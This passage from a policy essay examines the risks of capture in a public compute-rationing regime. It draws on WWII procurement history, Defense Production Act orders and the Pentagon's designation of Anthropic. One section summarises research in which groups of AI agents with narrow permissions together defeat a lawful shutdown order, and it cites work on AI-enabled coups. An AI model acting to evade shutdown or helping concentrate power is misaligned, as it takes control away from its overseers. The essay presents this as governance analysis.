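This puts the fourth and fifth premises in conflict. If refused customers can easily find another supplier, a self-serving refusal does little harm, but a refusal for safety does little good. If they can't, both kinds of refusal are effective.

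An outsider can sometimes tell the two apart by checking whether the seller's own products took the same cut in compute as everyone else's, and whether the cut ended when more chips arrived. Neither test is conclusive. For example, a company may have good technical reasons to spare its own products.

### Company-paid officials and wartime contracts

Public allocators can also have commercial interests. The War Production Board relied on "dollar-a-year men," executives who received a symbolic dollar from the government while their companies kept paying their salaries. Time reported that Nelson, the board's chairman, insisted he needed their talents.

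The historian Paul Koistinen, whom Gropman cites, thinks many of these executives cared more about protecting their own interests than about organising the economy for war. Gropman adds that many historians agree. Nelson left weapons purchases to the Army and Navy partly because his staff would otherwise have been buying from the industries they came from.

Large firms received most of the work. The first row below comes from the board's official history, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Neglect of small business at the start of WWII* (2020), and the second comes from *Time*.

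| Period | Concentration of Army and Navy contracts |
|---|---|
| June to December 1940 | 60 per cent to 20 firms, 86.4 per cent to 100 |
| Year to 31 May 1941 | 31.3 per cent to 6 firms, about 74 per cent to 56 |

Roosevelt created the board only in January 1942, so its executives can't have caused this. Time attributed it to how few companies knew how to make munitions. The official history adds that investigators kept reminding military buyers that they were personally responsible for their contracts, and that an order split among many small firms was more likely to go wrong. Rules meant to prevent misconduct therefore pushed the buyers towards the biggest companies. Similarly, an official who would be blamed for every dangerous AI agent would probably rather give chips to Microsoft than to an unknown startup.

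The pattern continued under the board. About 100 firms received most of the contracts, and Nelson said he didn't have enough staff to approach all of the country's 184,000 manufacturers. Many small firms went bankrupt because they couldn't get an allotment of raw materials. Heath (1972) describes the government's policy as ambivalent because it tried to placate defenders of small business while giving most contracts and scarce materials to big companies.

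By 1944 the 250 largest corporations ran two-thirds of American manufacturing plant by value, according to a Senate report that Time covered after the war. Critics of the report replied that only big firms had the tools for mass production, and that the country had gained a net 400,000 firms in the previous two years. The distribution of contracts across states depended mostly on 1939 factory capacity and much less on the 1944 election. Capable firms seem to have won most contracts on their merits, and winning them made the firms bigger. A compute ration could unintentionally favour incumbents in the same way.

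### Companies that ask for an order

Recent uses of the Defense Production Act come closer to what Stigler described. In March 2026 the Energy Department ordered Sable Offshore, a Houston oil company, to restart a California pipeline that state regulators had kept offline after a 2015 spill. Sable had asked the department for such an order. Its whole business depended on the pipeline, and its market value had fallen from about $3.2 billion to about $600 million. *Trump Wields Defense Production Act to Promote Fossil Fuels* (Dodge and Tucker, 2026) reports that Sable's chief executive, James Flores, was a longtime contributor to Donald Trump's campaigns.

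The Justice Department supported the order with an opinion that the Act can override conflicting state law. Oil was flowing within days. California sued for trespass, and Sable asked a federal court to confirm that it did not have to follow the state's rules.

Dodge and Tucker call the order an apparent handout to a donor. The donations don't prove that, because the administration had declared an energy emergency in January 2025 and wanted more oil during a price shock that followed its attack on Iran. But the order was very valuable to Sable and required no public spending. If the courts accept the Justice Department's reading, an AI company could ask for a priority order and then argue that a state's safety or data-centre rules no longer applied to it.

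In an earlier case, the first Trump administration used the Defense Production Act in 2020, at the meat industry's request, to keep meat plants open despite state orders that closed them to protect workers from Covid-19. Two federal judges upheld the administration's order. The government could reasonably say that people needed food, and the companies plainly benefited as well.

Critics on both left and right see a pattern in how presidents have used the Defense Production Act. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have used it to subsidise industries they favour, under a definition of national defence that keeps expanding. Dodge and Tucker, writing for the left-leaning Roosevelt Institute, would keep the Act because they expect the country to need it in future crises.

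### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In the Anthropic dispute, the government was the customer. When Anthropic would not drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of its technology in government contracts. According to Axios' *Scoop*, OpenAI and Google agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for "all lawful purposes" in classified work, and both say their agreements are consistent with the same two limits.

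In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one of Anthropic's two supply chain risk designations was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

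The government's argument has some force, because a commander who relies on a model needs to know that its developer won't alter or withdraw it in the middle of an operation. But any developer that updates its own models, including OpenAI and Google, has some influence over them. The government's behaviour also fits badly with the designation. By April the National Security Agency was using Mythos, and the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies work around the designation. One person told Axios the effort was a way to "save face".

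The case matters for rationing regardless of which court was right. A safety allocator needs the ability to change or withdraw a model, which the Pentagon treated as a threat. A company that refuses a powerful customer on safety grounds may therefore suffer serious consequences. If the government had also controlled a national compute ration, it could have reduced the supply of chips Anthropic uses to serve everyone else.

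### Compute and political power

Control of compute could matter even more inside the armed forces. In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) ask how civilian leaders could keep the legal power to stop a military AI system but lose the practical ability to do so. Unlike Stigler, they use "capture" to mean that a control function has failed and nobody has an independent way to restore it, whether or not anyone intended this.

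In a model worked through by hand, five AI agents help run a military cloud. Each has a narrow, legitimate job, such as restarting services that have stopped. No single agent could defeat a lawful order to shut down a dangerous system, but 10 of the 31 possible groups of agents could, because one agent's permitted action made another's possible. Emergency powers combined in the same way. None of the four powers was enough alone to let the system start running again, but 7 of their 16 possible combinations were.

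The paper contains no experiment and doesn't estimate how often real systems have this weakness. Its practical lesson is that an inspector who approves each agent or emergency power separately can miss a danger that appears only when they work together. This matters for a compute ration, which would probably rely on such agents to schedule jobs and enforce limits.

Sahoo and Shenk say that control of compute can at most make it possible to seize political power. Officials, commanders and company staff would still have to go along. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that this safeguard may weaken, because advanced AI could do the work of people who might otherwise refuse. In their view, a small group with exclusive access to the strongest models would need far fewer allies. The risk depends in large part on how far governments let AI replace officials and soldiers.

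An allocator could abuse its power through decisions that look like technical judgements about scarce supply. For example, it could call an opposition party's campaign software low priority, or delay chips for a newspaper that uses AI to search leaked documents.

### Criteria, and who applies them

The first possible safeguard is to publish the criteria before a shortage. If Google had announced that every large customer would lose the same percentage of capacity, Meta could have checked whether it was treated fairly. But published criteria did not prevent the Sable order, because "national defence" is broad enough to include an oil pipeline. The criteria have to depend on facts that outsiders can verify, such as how many GPU-hours each customer used. A rule against agents "likely to cause serious harm" leaves the allocator with nearly as much discretion as before, and a more detailed rule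 shows fraudsters what to claim in order to qualify.

An allocator with no stake in the outcome would address the main complaint against the hyperscalers. The American electricity grid is one model. Since 1996, FERC has expected the staff of independent grid operators to have no financial interest in the companies that trade on their grids.

Nelson raised the problem that the people with the necessary skills work for the industry. A compute allocator could hire them, make them sell their shares and bar them from decisions about former employers. Those rules would not have protected Anthropic, because the Pentagon had no shares at stake but was a party to the contract dispute and also issued the designation. A body that buys AI services should therefore not decide which AI companies get chips.

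### Protecting small users

A guaranteed floor reserves a minimum supply for small users. Wartime officials used a version of this when they restricted small refrigerator makers less severely than large ones. The rule was easy to enforce because each factory's past sales were on record.

Small firms gain little from an agency that advocates for them unless they also have a fixed allotment. According to *World War II and the "Crisis" of Small Business* (2011), Senator Joseph O'Mahoney feared that concentrated contracts would tie big business to big government. The government set up the Smaller War Plants Corporation in 1942, but Heath concluded that the war effort never used small firms effectively.

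Reserving 1 per cent of the Blackwell chips in Epoch AI's estimate would give 10,000 small users about 2,400 GPU-hours a month each, or three or four chips running all the time. This would protect startups while taking little from other users, but it would also create a way to evade rationing. The fraud ring described earlier needs 720 chips and could get them by posing as about 210 small companies. The reserve would therefore need real identity checks, which cost small users more, relative to their size, than large ones.

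Auctions remove much of the allocator's discretion and most of the rent. The winner pays the market price, so the $2.6 million in the earlier example goes to the public instead of to whoever lobbied best. An auction would also have ended the private discounts that the FTC found. But big companies can outbid startups, so the allocator would have to set aside some chips for small bidders.

Large firms sometimes use small ones to win a set-aside. In an American auction of radio spectrum that ended in 2015, two small companies claimed $3.3 billion in small-business discounts. The Federal Communications Commission refused the discounts because the satellite television company Dish owned 85 per cent of each company. Auctions also do not stop a rich fraudster from buying compute, so the allocator would have to exclude dangerous operators first.

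### Ways to undo a bad decision

Appeals protect people only if they are decided quickly. *War Production in 1944* covers the War Production Board's appeals process alongside its enforcement. Anthropic was challenging its designation in court by March 2026, and the two rulings came in August and September. A large company can survive that wait, but a startup without chips for six months would probably lose its customers, and nobody could give it back the lost computing time.

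An appeal against a compute rationing decision would have to finish within days. In the meantime, the operator could keep a reduced supply unless its agents posed an immediate danger. Outsiders would also need a right to appeal. California could challenge the Sable order only in court, and the oil was flowing before a judge could rule.

Expiry dates limit how long a captured allocator can do damage, but they can be weak when renewal is routine. Congress has never restored the Defense Production Act's requisition and price powers since they lapsed, but it has renewed the rest of the Act dozens of times. The War Production Board also continued into peacetime under another name.

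Sahoo and Shenk recommend that nobody be able to renew their own emergency powers, and that institutions test how they would return to normal before they need to. A compute ration could also end automatically once the share of rented chips in use had stayed below some level for a month, which would suit a market where rents can fall by a quarter within weeks. But a dangerous operator might wait for the ration to end, so an order against a named operator should last longer than the general ration.

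Public records helped in wartime. In 1941, Senator Harry Truman warned against contracts that made "the big men bigger", and the Senate created a committee under him to investigate defence spending. According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office, the Army revised its contract awards after a public report. Truman's committee awarded no contracts, so it had little reason to protect the officials who did.

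Records would help most with private refusals, which leave almost no trace. Neither Google nor Meta would comment on the Gemini cap. The FTC could demand internal documents, but it withheld company names from many of its findings to protect trade secrets, so readers can't tell which cloud company turned startups away. A public register could list each refusal, the stated reason and the size of the allotment. Entries would need to be published a few months late, because attackers could use a current list to find security companies that were short of chips.

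Safeguards can also fail. Sahoo and Shenk warn that measures to keep an AI system under control may concentrate power in an emergency committee or strengthen those already in office. An appeal board that the allocator appoints, for example, would make the allocator's decisions look legitimate but change very few of them.

### Having no allocator

Without a public allocator, price and private discretion would determine who gets compute. A profitable fraud operation could outbid a hospital, and startups would still wait behind customers with long-term contracts. The five largest hyperscalers would still own most of the chips and could favour their own products.

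Several private sellers tend to turn away fewer harmless customers than one public allocator would, but they let more dangerous ones through. Suppose each decision-maker wrongly refuses a harmless customer 20 per cent of the time and correctly refuses a dangerous one 80 per cent of the time. With one allocator, a fifth of harmless customers get nothing and a fifth of dangerous ones get through. With three sellers deciding independently, fewer than 1 per cent of harmless customers are refused by all three, but 49 per cent of dangerous customers are accepted by at least one. Harmless customers would do worse in a real shortage, because all three sellers may be full.

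Public capture can also happen without a compute ration. The Sable order and the Anthropic designation both happened under existing powers. A ration would add a stronger power to those, and the value of capturing it would depend on how much the allocator decides.

In the earlier example with fraud, coding and hospital agents, most of the gain came from refusing compute to the fraud agents. Ranking the honest users, which is the part most worth lobbying over, added only $20. An allocator that could refuse dangerous operators but not rank anyone else would therefore keep most of the benefit and give lobbyists much less to gain.

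Such an allocator could still misuse its power to refuse. If it admitted the fraud agents and turned away half of the coding companies to help the rest, 10 units of chip time would sit idle. Net social value would be $700, compared with $1,040 if the allocator refused honestly and $740 if there were no allocator. With these invented numbers, the power to refuse is worth having as long as the allocator abuses it less than about 88% of the time.

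That threshold is too generous to the allocator because there is only weak evidence that an honest allocator can recognise fraud agents, or that refusing them compute stops them. It also leaves out the harm a government could do by cutting off a political opponent's computing. That harm would be greatest where courts are slow or the government ignores them, because appeals, expiry dates and published records would give the opponent very little protection.
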